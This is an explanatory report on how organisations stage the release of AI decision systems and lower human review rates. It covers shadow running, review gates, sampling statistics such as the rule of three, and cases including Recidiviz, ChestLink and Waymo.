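# Human sampling and human review in the staged release of AI decision systems

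## What staged release with human review is

Staged release means putting an AI decision system into real use in steps, each with more cases, more authority or less human checking than the last. A decision system is software whose output settles what happens in a case, or will settle it unless someone intervenes, such as whether an employer pays an expense claim or a bank blocks a payment. People usually check every output at first, then a sample, then a smaller sample. The review rate is the share of outputs that a person checks, and the practical difficulty is knowing when an organisation has good grounds for lowering it.

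Human checking is still the main way builders find out whether such systems work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks. Among those whose agents were in production or pilot use, 74% relied on people to validate the outputs. Only 31 respondents answered that question, and the sample probably leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks, so the figure is rough. In interviews, teams also described releasing to their own employees first, because errors do less harm there and someone nearby can spot them.

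### Errors, serious errors and an example

An error is an output that is wrong by a stated standard, which must be set before errors can be counted. The standard may need to cover more than factual accuracy. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), review is complete when a responsible person confirms that an output is correct and appropriate for its use, and that they are willing to stand behind it. A serious error has consequences grave enough that the organisation counts it separately, since a low overall error rate can hide it.

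A hypothetical company uses an AI system to decide 2,000 expense claims a week. The system gets 2% of them wrong, or 40 a week, including two (0.1% of all claims) that are seriously wrong. An ordinary error might be a lunch allowance a few pounds too low. A serious one might be a refusal that leaves a junior employee to pay a large hotel bill, or the payment of a forged invoice. The company does not know either error rate and can only estimate them from what its reviewers find.

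When people check every claim, a reviewer has a chance to catch each of the 40 errors. At a review rate of 10%, reviewers read 200 claims a week. If those claims are chosen at random, they contain about four errors a week, and a serious one about every five weeks. The other 1,800 claims go unread and contain about 36 errors, nearly two of them serious. The checks now stop few individual errors and are mainly useful as evidence about the claims that nobody read.

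### What a stage can change

A new stage can give the system more cases, more authority or less human checking, and an organisation can change each of these separately.

Handling fewer cases limits the damage a given error rate can do. If the company began with claims from a single office, 100 a week, the same 2% error rate would produce two errors a week, compared with 40 in full use.

Authority is what an output can do by itself. Software may be allowed only to draft, to recommend, to act unless someone objects, or to act outright. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed lets its agent write bug reports for engineers but does not let it alter the live system. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposed framework for extending an agent's autonomy one skill at a time, lists what the agent may do and what people must do in separate columns. At first the agent only observes. It then produces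 isolated drafts, all of which a supervisor reviews before they take effect, and later it produces outputs intended for execution. In practice, authority and checking often change together. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, for instance, a practitioner must authorise every AI prescription renewal in the pilot's first phase.

Keeping the three apart matters because a change in one can force an unnoticed change in another. Suppose the expense company has enough reviewers to read 200 claims a week and then doubles the system's load from 2,000 claims a week to 4,000. The review rate falls from 10% to 5%, although nobody has judged the system reliable enough for lighter review.

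### A published scheme: Recidiviz's four phases

Recidiviz is a nonprofit that builds software for prisons and for probation and parole agencies. Its Meetings tool transcribes conversations between officers and the people they supervise, then drafts a case note. *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes the phases in which Recidiviz releases the tool. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

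| Phase | Officers testing the tool | Review by Recidiviz | Weekly cap | Notes that no Recidiviz reviewer reads, at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised | 1–2, with Recidiviz staff present | People read 100% within two business days | 20 meetings | 0 |
| 2. Limited unsupervised | Up to 5, working independently | People read 100%; automated grading runs in parallel | 50 meetings | 0 |
| 3. Capped unsupervised | Up to 10, with full caseloads | People read 10%, including all flagged notes | 200 meetings | 180 |
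| 4. General availability | Up to 20 | People read a "statistically meaningful" sample; automated grading covers 100% | None | Depends on the sample |

Phase 1 is close to a supervised trial. With only one or two officers and at most 20 meetings a week, Recidiviz staff can watch the tool in use, collect structured feedback and read every note. In Phase 2, staff no longer observe in person and the cap rises to 50 meetings a week, but people still read every note. A second AI system also starts grading the same notes, and Recidiviz can use the human grades to train and test it.

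The largest change comes in phase 3, when the cap quadruples and human review drops to a tenth of notes. At full volume, reviewers go from reading 50 notes a week to reading 20, the same number as in phase 1. Those 20 include every flagged note, so they are not all chosen at random. If the tool's testers and the automated grader flagged ten notes in total, reviewers would read only ten unflagged ones. Phase 4 lifts the cap. People still review every note flagged as faulty and a sample of those the automated grader passed, but Inagaki does not give the sample's size.

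Authority stays the same in every phase. According to *Meetings*, Recidiviz's product page for the tool, the officer who led the meeting must review and edit the draft before it enters the record. That officer is therefore supposed to read every note, whatever the phase. Recidiviz reduces only the second human check, which its own reviewers carry out.

Reviewers give each note one of Recidiviz's labels, based on what a mistake in it could lead to. A BAD note contains a serious error, meaning one that could cause the wrong administrative response. Inagaki's example is a note saying that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. A PARTIAL note has significant inaccuracies that cause hassle or erode trust but don't risk an adverse outcome, such as an action item assigned to the wrong person. A GOOD note is broadly accurate, with no more distortion than one would expect from a human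 notetaker.

The tool advances only if its BAD and PARTIAL rates both meet thresholds, which get stricter with each phase. A sustained spike in errors sends it back one phase. Stricter thresholds take more evidence to confirm, but phase 3 yields fewer human readings a week than phase 2. The automated grader has to supply the rest of the evidence, so the case for advancing the tool depends partly on the grader's accuracy.

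A headline figure such as "98% error free" can mislead because it counts a wrong timestamp the same as a false report of drug use. The expense system is also 98% error free, yet it makes two serious errors a week. Inagaki's objection, that such figures can only come from test data, goes too far, because Recidiviz's own thresholds are error rates from live meetings. Inagaki publishes neither the thresholds nor the rates the tool has achieved, so the scheme shows how an organisation designs stages but gives no evidence of how well they work.

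The tool is also a borderline case of a decision system. Recidiviz stresses that its AI supplies suggestions or summaries while people make the decisions, but the meeting notes inform those decisions. Inagaki accepts that a false note can affect whether someone qualifies for a programme, where they live, and whether they keep their liberty. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses a wider definition that includes any system that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision, and its examples include a summary that helps an officer determine eligibility.

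Experience with similar tools supports drawing the line more widely. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) describes research on AI transcription in social work across 17 UK local authorities. Social workers had caught false reports of suicidal ideation in the drafts. They spent anywhere from a few minutes to hours checking a draft. Parker warns that an error nobody catches could end up as evidence in court. An official who wasn't at the meeting may have little besides the note to rely on.

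### How it differs from a laboratory test and a software rollout

A laboratory test runs a system on prepared cases, and the result doesn't affect anyone's claim. The Canadian guide usefully classes running a system on sample data as testing, but classes even a small pilot as production once its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. Staged release is for production, where the system may not perform as well as it did in testing.

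Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured part of the gap by running six document-heavy financial services workflows across four model families and three tool set-ups, for a total of 72 configurations. Of these, 57 cleared the demonstration bar, which required one correct run on one case. Only 32 cleared the production bar, which required sustained accuracy, repeatable results, verifiable sources and informative confidence scores. Both bars were bench tests, so the comparison leaves out any changes that occur when real users arrive.

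That further change can be large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with help from a language model. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?*. People using the models did so in roughly a third of cases, no better than the control group, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so the percentages should not be carried over to current systems. The gap is still instructive because the outcome in use also depended on what people asked the model and what they made of its answers.

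Ordinary software is also released gradually. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending a small part of a service's traffic to a new version and comparing it with the rest. If a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Capping the cases that a decision system handles limits harm in the same way.

The measurements used in an ordinary staged software release can miss a wrong decision. Google lists correctness as a possible metric for its example, a simple web service, but chooses response time and HTTP return codes, the signals by which a server reports success or failure. An AI system can wrongly refuse an expense claim and still respond quickly with a success code. The rollout criteria in the Australian Government's *Statement 36*, part of a standard for government AI, likewise include traffic shifting and health checks. An agency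 needs these, but they wouldn't detect the wrong refusal. Someone who knows the expenses policy has to look at the claim. Waiting for consequences is a poor substitute. Pan and colleagues, for example, describe an AI agent for insurance whose builders got feedback only through later financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

### The argument for lighter review

Inagaki acknowledges that Recidiviz cannot have someone read every case note forever. The common solution is to check fewer outputs once the checked ones have proved good enough. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a deployed system that gives human auditors a reference answer for each case. The auditors check every case for now, but the plan is to let high-confidence cases gradually bypass them as accuracy improves. The scheme defines confidence as agreement between the software and the auditors.

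The case for lighter review is an inference from outputs that people have read to outputs that nobody will read, and it depends on several premises. If any of them is false, the system may still be good, but the record of past checks no longer justifies the lighter review.

1. **Reviewers checked enough outputs.** A random 200 expense claims contain, on average, a fifth of a serious error. A week in which reviewers find none is what the company should expect even though the system makes two a week.

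2. **The checked outputs represent the rest.** If reviewers read only small claims, their results reveal little about large ones. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send low-confidence outputs to experts and also draw a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that second step they would learn nothing about the outputs they had chosen to trust.

3. **The reviewers' standard was right.** Agreement is not the same as correctness. If the reviewers and the system share a misreading of the travel policy, they will agree on the wrong answer every time.

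4. **The reviewers noticed the errors in front of them.** *The Digital Apprentice* tracks the share of outputs that needed a human correction. Reviewers who caught half of the expense system's errors would record a correction rate of about 1% where the true error rate is 2%, and reviewers who approved everything would record zero.

5. **The pass rule was sound.** Someone has to turn a set of verdicts into permission to check less. A manager who tries again every week until a lucky sample clears the bar has a rule that almost any system will eventually pass.

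6. **Future cases, and the system itself, will resemble past ones.** The company may open an office abroad or rewrite its policy. The software can change too: Inagaki warns that the underlying AI models may shift unpredictably, so last month's error rate may not hold next month.

7. **Nobody is owed a human decision regardless.** An employee whose claim the system refuses might be entitled to have a person consider it, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than people do. No quantity of checked claims bears on that.

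## Checking before a decision takes effect and checking afterwards

A person can check the system's decision on an expense claim before or after the company acts on it. Checking beforehand can stop a wrong payment or refusal, while checking afterwards can at best repair the damage. Both give the same evidence about the error rate. Organisations have four main ways of involving people, and they often combine them.

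The most cautious approach is shadow running, in which the system processes real cases but its outputs have no effect. The expense system would judge all 2,000 claims a week while staff kept deciding them by hand. Its 40 errors would harm nobody, and the company could compare every output with a human decision.

A review gate is a point at which a person must approve an output before it takes effect. It prevents only the errors that the reviewer notices. The reviewer's corrections also give a rough measure of how often the system goes wrong, but every gated case has to wait for a reviewer.

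In retrospective review, a person checks an output after it has taken effect. This is too late to prevent an error in that output, but it can reveal a fault that the company then fixes for later claims. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, argues that tests before release cannot replace checks afterwards.

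Escalation means the system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. This prevents errors only in the cases it hands over. If the expense system misreads a receipt and nothing about the claim triggers a handover, nobody sees the mistake. Reviewing escalated cases also reveals little about the error rate among the cases the system kept.

### What shadow running leaves out

Shadow running is good at exposing differences between test data and live data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The team ran it on new patients without showing clinicians the predictions, so no child's treatment depended on them. On a scale where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, the model had scored 0.90 on its test set. On live cases it scored 0.50, and at the chosen threshold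 it labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team converted the new images, the score rose to about 0.85.

*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on software upgrades for embodied agents, AI systems that act through a physical body such as a robot. Isolated tests accounted for 60% of the faults detected, and shadow running for the other 40%. Unstable retries after a failed action appeared only under live timing.

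Shadow running cannot show the effects of acting on a model's outputs, because nobody acts on them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year. Over the following year, 22 of them used homelessness services, including 17 whom the existing rental assistance process had missed. This is evidence about the predictions, but it doesn't establish that rental assistance would have kept those 17 people housed. The researchers planned a randomised trial to find out whether such help works.

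Staff behaviour is also missing from the record. In an NHS project, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the team hid the AI's outputs from radiologists. This removed the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little scrutiny, but it also prevented the team from measuring how much of that bias the tool would cause. Claimants may also change their behaviour. If employees learn that the expense system never questions a taxi fare under £20, some will submit more of these claims, and the company won't see this while people still make the decisions.

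Published trials do little to fill the gap. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them. Most reported technical scores, and relatively few discussed how people would interact with the tool. Formal guidelines for running such trials still did not exist in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

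The usual next step is a small live release. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running first for high-risk uses. Where outputs influence what users do, it recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria that the organisation sets in advance.

### ChestLink: from old X-rays to autonomous reports

ChestLink is software designed to report on chest X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal and escalate all others to radiologists. The Lithuanian company Oxipit developed it, and the Swedish medical imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026).

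Oxipit describes three stages in introducing ChestLink. It first runs the software on a hospital's past X-rays, perhaps a couple of years' worth, and compares the results with the original reports. This takes between three weeks and three months and gives the hospital an estimate of what share of X-rays the software could clear. Oxipit puts that share between a few per cent and 60%, depending on the hospital. ChestLink then runs in the background on new X-rays while radiologists report as usual, and staff from both organisations examine the mismatches. Finally, where regulators allow it, ChestLink issues reports on the X-rays it rates as normal with high certainty, and periodic audits continue.

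The middle stage can take two forms. As Oxipit describes it, the stage is shadow running. *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (MedImaging International, 2022) instead describes Oxipit's medical staff and the hospital's radiologists validating ChestLink's reports, which is closer to a gate. A Norwegian pilot that Oxipit (2025) announced also has ChestLink draft preliminary reports for radiologists. A hospital that hears "supervised operation" should therefore ask whether the radiologist sees the software's answer before giving their own.

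Oxipit claims that ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision before certification, and that its sensitivity is 99.9%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the software does not clear. A hospital that plans to stop reading the cleared X-rays needs to know instead what share of the cleared X-rays are abnormal.

The share of abnormal cases a system misses can differ a good deal from the share of its cleared cases that are abnormal. *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of ChestLink on 9,579 past X-rays from Oulu in Finland. ChestLink cleared 1,692 correctly and nine wrongly. Its sensitivity was 99.8%, meaning it missed about 0.2% of abnormal X-rays, but about one in 189 of the X-rays it cleared had a confirmed abnormality. These were slightly enlarged hearts,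 faint opacities and a small collection of fluid, none of them critical. One author worked for Oxipit, which makes ChestLink. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* summarises a larger British comparison in which ChestLink cleared 9,821 X-rays, of which 15 (0.15%) had clinically significant abnormalities.

The choice of denominator matters even more in a trial of a rival product, Annalise. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran it silently at five NHS sites and reported in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* that it had 31 clinically significant misses among 63,083 X-rays, a rate of 0.05%. But radiologists would still have read the 50,661 X-rays that the software called abnormal. The rate among the 12,422 it called normal was 0.25%, five times as high.

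All three comparisons started from the original clinical reports, so an abnormality that the first clinician missed could easily go unnoticed. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* describes a Danish study in which specialists read 1,529 patients' X-rays again without seeing the AI's results. The AI tool's one critical miss was a case of pneumonia that the hospital's report had also called normal, so a comparison with that report would have counted the AI's result as correct.

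Hospitals may also stay at the middle stage for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Leiden University Medical Centre had validated ChestLink on about 20,000 X-rays, according to Oxipit, but had not moved to autonomous reporting because it understood the law to require a physician's validation. A Lithuanian clinic is harder to classify. Oxipit reports that ChestLink handles about 80% of the clinic's occupational health X-rays autonomously and that the examining physician can proceed at once. Reimbursement rules still require a radiologist to sign every report. If the radiologist signs after the physician has acted, the signature is retrospective review, even though it looks like approval on paper.

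### Previewing an action and carrying it out

A decision system makes decisions and carries them out, and either step can fail without the other. GitHub, which hosts software projects, distinguishes the two steps in its guidance for Agentic Workflows, a product that lets AI agents do chores such as sorting bug reports. GitHub (2026) released the product for public preview in June.

GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a preview in which the agent does all its work, but the software lists the changes the agent would have made, for a person to read, instead of making them. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* places this preview between a report-only stage and what it calls shadow evaluation, in which the agent makes changes to a safe target outside the live system. In GitHub's *TrialOps*, for example, a command creates a temporary private project to receive the agent's real outputs. The term "shadow evaluation"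 is confusing here, because shadow running as defined in this report is closer to the preview.

GitHub recommends the preview when the main worry is the agent's judgement. It recommends the safe target when the worry is the write path, meaning the software and permissions through which a decision takes effect. Suppose the expense system previews a payment of £86 to an employee, which is the right amount, and a reviewer approves it. Two copies of the payment program then pick up the same claim, and the employee receives £172. A trial run against a copy of the payment ledger might have caught this error, which the reviewer could not have seen in the preview, but it would not have tested whether £86 was the right amount.

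The guidance also tells teams to save each prediction when the system makes it, rather than reconstruct it later from logs. Otherwise, a company that compares shadow outputs with human decisions could score predictions the system never made.

### How many errors get through a gate

Suppose the system handles N cases a week and gets a share e of them wrong, which makes N × e errors. People check a random share r of the outputs. The catch rate c is the probability that a reviewer who sees a wrong output marks it as wrong. An error is stopped only if both things happen, a reviewer sees it and the reviewer notices it, and the probability of that is r × c. The expected number of wrong decisions that take effect is therefore:

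**N × e × (1 − r × c)**

The expense company's system makes N × e = 2,000 × 0.02 = 40 errors a week. This example assumes that reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the decisions they check; the evidence on real catch rates comes later. If they check every decision, 40 × (1 − 0.7) = 12 errors still get through each week. If they check a random 10%, 40 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.7) = 37.2 get through. Of the two serious errors the system makes each week, an average of 0.6 get through if reviewers check everything and 1.86 if they check 10%.

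Review rate and catch rate matter equally here. A reviewer who reads every claim and notices a tenth of the errors misses 36 of the 40, the same number as a reviewer who reads a tenth of the claims and notices every error in them.

The formula assumes that errors are equally easy to catch, that reviewers correct what they mark, and that they don't overturn correct decisions. It also assumes a random sample. If the company could pick out the riskier claims, a 10% check would stop more errors, but the results would describe the remaining claims less directly.

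A random 10% gate therefore protects weakly, stopping only 2.8 of 40 errors a week, but it is much more useful for measuring the error rate. Over ten weeks reviewers would read 2,000 claims and mark about 28 errors, an apparent error rate of 1.4%. This is below the true 2% because reviewers miss some errors, but it would still rise if the system got noticeably worse. Reviewing the same claims retrospectively would give the same estimate without making 200 employees a week wait. The company could no longer stop those 2.8 errors a week in advance, though it could still reverse some of them.

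The sample can protect people indirectly. If reviewers find that the system misreads receipts in one currency, the company can correct the fault and recheck every claim in that currency. How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly the company acts on the finding and whether the errors share a cause.

### Reviewer hours and the reason for volume caps

Suppose a proper check of one expense claim takes six minutes. Suppose also that the system and the staff disagree on 80 claims a week during shadow running, about half of them because the staff were wrong. The stages then compare as follows.

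| Stage | Claims the system handles each week | Claims reviewers check | Checking hours | System errors that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 2,000 | 80 mismatches | 8, besides deciding every claim by hand | 0 |
| Gate on every claim, one office | 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Gate on every claim, whole company | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 12 |
| Gate on a random 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 37.2 |
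| Retrospective review of a random 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 40, of which reviewers later find 2.8 |

A full gate for the whole company needs about six full-time reviewers and may save little labour compared with doing the work by hand. Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports a trial of nearly 12,000 X-rays in which AI cut radiologists' average reading time by 15%, from about 189 seconds to 160. Most of the labour remains as long as a person has to check every case properly, so even a gate that works well comes under pressure.

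Leiden's figures show how much time a hospital could save by checking fewer results before they take effect. Before it adopted ChestLink, the hospital spent three to four minutes on each of 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day, a total of four to nearly seven hours. If radiologists no longer read the 15–20% that the software could clear, they would save 36 to 80 minutes a day.

Volume caps exist because reviewer time is limited. An expense company with 20 hours of reviewer time a week can check 200 claims. If it caps the system at 200 claims a week, every claim is checked and about 1.2 errors get through, compared with 37.2 if it spreads the same hours over 2,000 claims. The cap is the available hours divided by the product of the review rate and the hours per check. Recidiviz's caps in its first two phases make sense for the same reason.

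Without a cap, growth lowers the share of decisions that people review. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes this risk at insurers. In the expense example, reviewers who read 200 random claims a week catch 2.8 errors whether the system handles 2,000 claims or 10,000. At 10,000 claims, another 197 errors get through.

A gate can fail less visibly when the organisation keeps the review rate at 100% but lacks the staff for it. With 180 hours available for 200 hours of work, the company falls 200 claims further behind every week, and after five weeks 1,000 employees are waiting for an answer. If reviewers read faster to keep up and their catch rate drops from 70% to 50%, 20 errors a week get through instead of 12, while the official review rate stays at 100%.

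### Three hard cases

Suppose the system pays £60 for a taxi ride that cost £16. Payroll can recover the difference next month, but only if somebody finds the mistake. A retrospective check of a random 10% of payments, with a 70% catch rate, finds only 7% of such mistakes. An overpaid employee also has less reason to report the error than an underpaid one. The company might reasonably accept the loss on small overpayments, but it shouldn't treat every payment as reversible, because money sent to someone who forged an invoice may be impossible to recover.

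Suppose the system also decides requests for travel advances, and it wrongly refuses one from an employee who can't afford the flight without it. A retrospective reviewer would read the case after the trip had passed, when the company could no longer undo the refusal. A gate is worth the delay here if reviewers answer before the employee has to book. If refusals make up a tenth of the system's decisions, a gate on every refusal takes the same 20 hours a week as a random 10% check, but it stops 70% of wrong refusals instead of 7%. The company would still need to sample approvals, because the gate would show reviewers only refusals. GitHub's staged mode allows a similar split, since a team can hold the agent's code changes as previews while its comments go out immediately.

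A gate offers little protection if its reviewer can't realistically reject a claim. One reviewer with a 37.5-hour week and 2,000 claims to approve has about 67 seconds for each. Even with more time, they may lack the receipts they need, or have to defend every rejection to a manager whose target is fast payment. Some checks described as gates have a time limit, after which the claim goes through unless someone has objected. These aren't gates, because the decision can take effect without anyone's approval. Where approval is compulsory but hurry and pressure have cut the catch rate to 5%, 38 of the 40 weekly errors get through, slightly more than if a careful reviewer checked a random tenth of the claims.

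## How many outputs to check

The number of outputs to check depends on what the organisation wants to learn. It may want to estimate the system's error rate, to show that the rate is below a limit, or to find at least one error if the system makes any. If the expense company reads 149 random claims, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one error of some kind. To estimate the error rate to within a fifth of its value, it would need to read about 4,800.

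### The binomial model

All these calculations start from the same model, which treats each checked output as a separate draw with the same probability p of being wrong. The probability that n checked outputs contain exactly k errors is then:

**C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n outputs are wrong. The model assumes that reviewers pick outputs at random, that an error in one output doesn't make an error in the next more likely, and that the error rate stays the same throughout. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they read, which is optimistic. The calculations below keep this last assumption unless they give a catch rate.

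The number of errors in a sample varies a lot by chance. If a system has a 2% error rate, a weekly random sample of 200 claims will contain four errors on average, but exactly four in only about one week in five. It will contain one or none in about one week in eleven, and eight or more in about one week in twenty. A manager who sees one error in March and eight in April may think the system has broken when it hasn't changed.

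### Estimating the error rate

Suppose reviewers check 200 random claims and find four errors. They would estimate an error rate of 2%, which is the true rate in this example, though the company can't know that. The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of error rates consistent with the sample. Its upper end is the rate at which a sample of 200 would contain four or fewer errors 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which it would contain four or more errors 2.5% of the time. Here the interval runs from 0.55% to 5.04%, or from 11 to 101 errors in 2,000 claims a week.

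The interval's 95% confidence level means that if the company drew many samples and calculated an interval from each by the same method, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

A common shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives 0.06% to 3.94%, which makes the system look safer than the evidence allows. The shortcut works only when a sample contains many errors. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study of driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock reserved it for cases where they expected more than 30 failures.

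Often only the top of the range, called the upper bound, matters. It is the highest error rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence, usually 95%. If the full 5% risk of being wrong is placed on that side, the upper bound for four errors in 200 is 4.5%. A company that had promised to keep errors below 3% could not yet say it had done so, even though the true rate is 2%.

Checking more outputs narrows the interval, but slowly. After ten weeks, reviewers might have found 40 errors in 2,000 claims, which gives an interval of 1.4% to 2.7%. That is a little over a quarter as wide as the interval after one week, for ten times the work.

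The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on how many errors reviewers find. Kalra and Paddock calculate the number needed by dividing 1.96 by the desired relative precision and squaring the result. For an estimate within a fifth of the true rate, that is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or about 96 errors. At an error rate of 2%, reviewers would have to read about 4,800 claims, which would take 24 weeks at 200 a week. For serious errors, at a rate of 0.1%, they would need about 96,000 claims and more than nine years. By then the company would have replaced the system several times, so for serious errors it is more realistic to test whether the rate is below a limit.

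### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read 200 random claims and find no serious error. If a share p of all claims is seriously wrong, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

**Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For 200 claims it is 1.49%. A week in which reviewers find no seriously wrong claims in the sample is therefore compatible with the system making about 30 a week, 15 times as many as it really makes.

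The formula has a shortcut, the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small error rates the upper bound is close to 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. At 30 checks, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. Changing the 0.05 gives a bound at a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out. At 99% confidence, the shortcut becomes about 4.6/n.

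Drug safety specialists have used the rule for decades. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, medical writers first discussed it in 1975, and regulators now tell companies in guidance to use it for some side effects that never appeared in trials. The same article notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more frequent than it is. This happens because the bound reflects how little evidence there is. A bound of 1.49% means that 200 checks cannot rule out that 1.49% of expense claims are seriously wrong, not that this share is expected to be.

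To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 0.1% of outputs, the company needs to check about 3,000 outputs and find no serious errors, which takes 15 weeks at 200 a week. If it finds a few, it could still show this, but doing so would take considerably longer.

| Serious errors found | Checks needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Weeks at 200 checks a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 15 |
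| 1 | About 4,740 | 24 |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 32 |
| 3 | About 7,750 | 39 |

These figures hold only if the company fixes the number of checks beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look favourable weakens the guarantee. A system also needs a true rate of serious errors well below the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its rate is exactly 0.1%, it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 checks without a serious error.

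Sometimes a clean sample is unrealistic. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of an inhaled painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the rule of three would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 such events anyway, so they also planned comparison groups. The expense company may be in the same position. If its staff also made serious errors when they decided claims by hand, it would learn more by comparing the system's error rate with theirs than by waiting for a clean sample.

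Whether reviewers find errors also depends on how thoroughly they look, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells researchers to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the serious errors they read, the company needs about 4,300 checks with no serious errors found to get the same assurance as 3,000 such checks by reviewers who miss none.

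### Rare harms and the driverless car calculation

The rarer the harm, the longer the clean record has to be. Kalra and Paddock made this point about driverless cars when Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three, applied to miles instead of claims, gives this figure as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

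Estimating the death rate to within a fifth would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish this kind of safety by test driving cars before putting them on sale.

Driving that distance is now feasible. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But it did so as a working taxi service, so the evidence about rare harms came after release. Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving would not provide it in advance.

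The new figures also show that a large improvement is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. A gap this large is convincing even with so few events. The figures are less informative about deaths alone, because Waymo groups them with serious injuries. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, too few to support much of a comparison.

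One objection to the RAND calculation is that it ignores everything engineers know about a car before its first mile. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* prefers to ask how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. The expense company could reason the same way if it had good test results, but it would then have to explain why tests on prepared expense claims should count as evidence about live ones.

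### Finding at least one error

An organisation may not need an error rate at all. It may only want an alarm, so that a single bad finding starts an investigation. The probability that n random checks include at least one error is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

A sample of 200 expense claims has a 98% chance of including at least one error of any kind, but only an 18% chance of including a serious one. For a 50% chance of including a serious error, the company would need to check about 700 claims, which would take three and a half weeks.

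If 0.1% of outputs contain a serious error, checking about 3,000 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the same reason, if about 3,000 checks find no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 0.1%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) bases its proposal on this formula. Independent auditors would question researchers at AI companies about work that AI largely produced, to find out whether anyone responsible for it understands it. If nobody does, the company would have to stop releasing systems that depend on the work until somebody does. The first three rows below give the paper's figures for the number of audits needed to find at least one failure. The last two apply the same formula to the expense system.

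| Share of cases that fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 2% (all expense errors) | 35 | 114 | 228 |
| 0.1% (serious expense errors) | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

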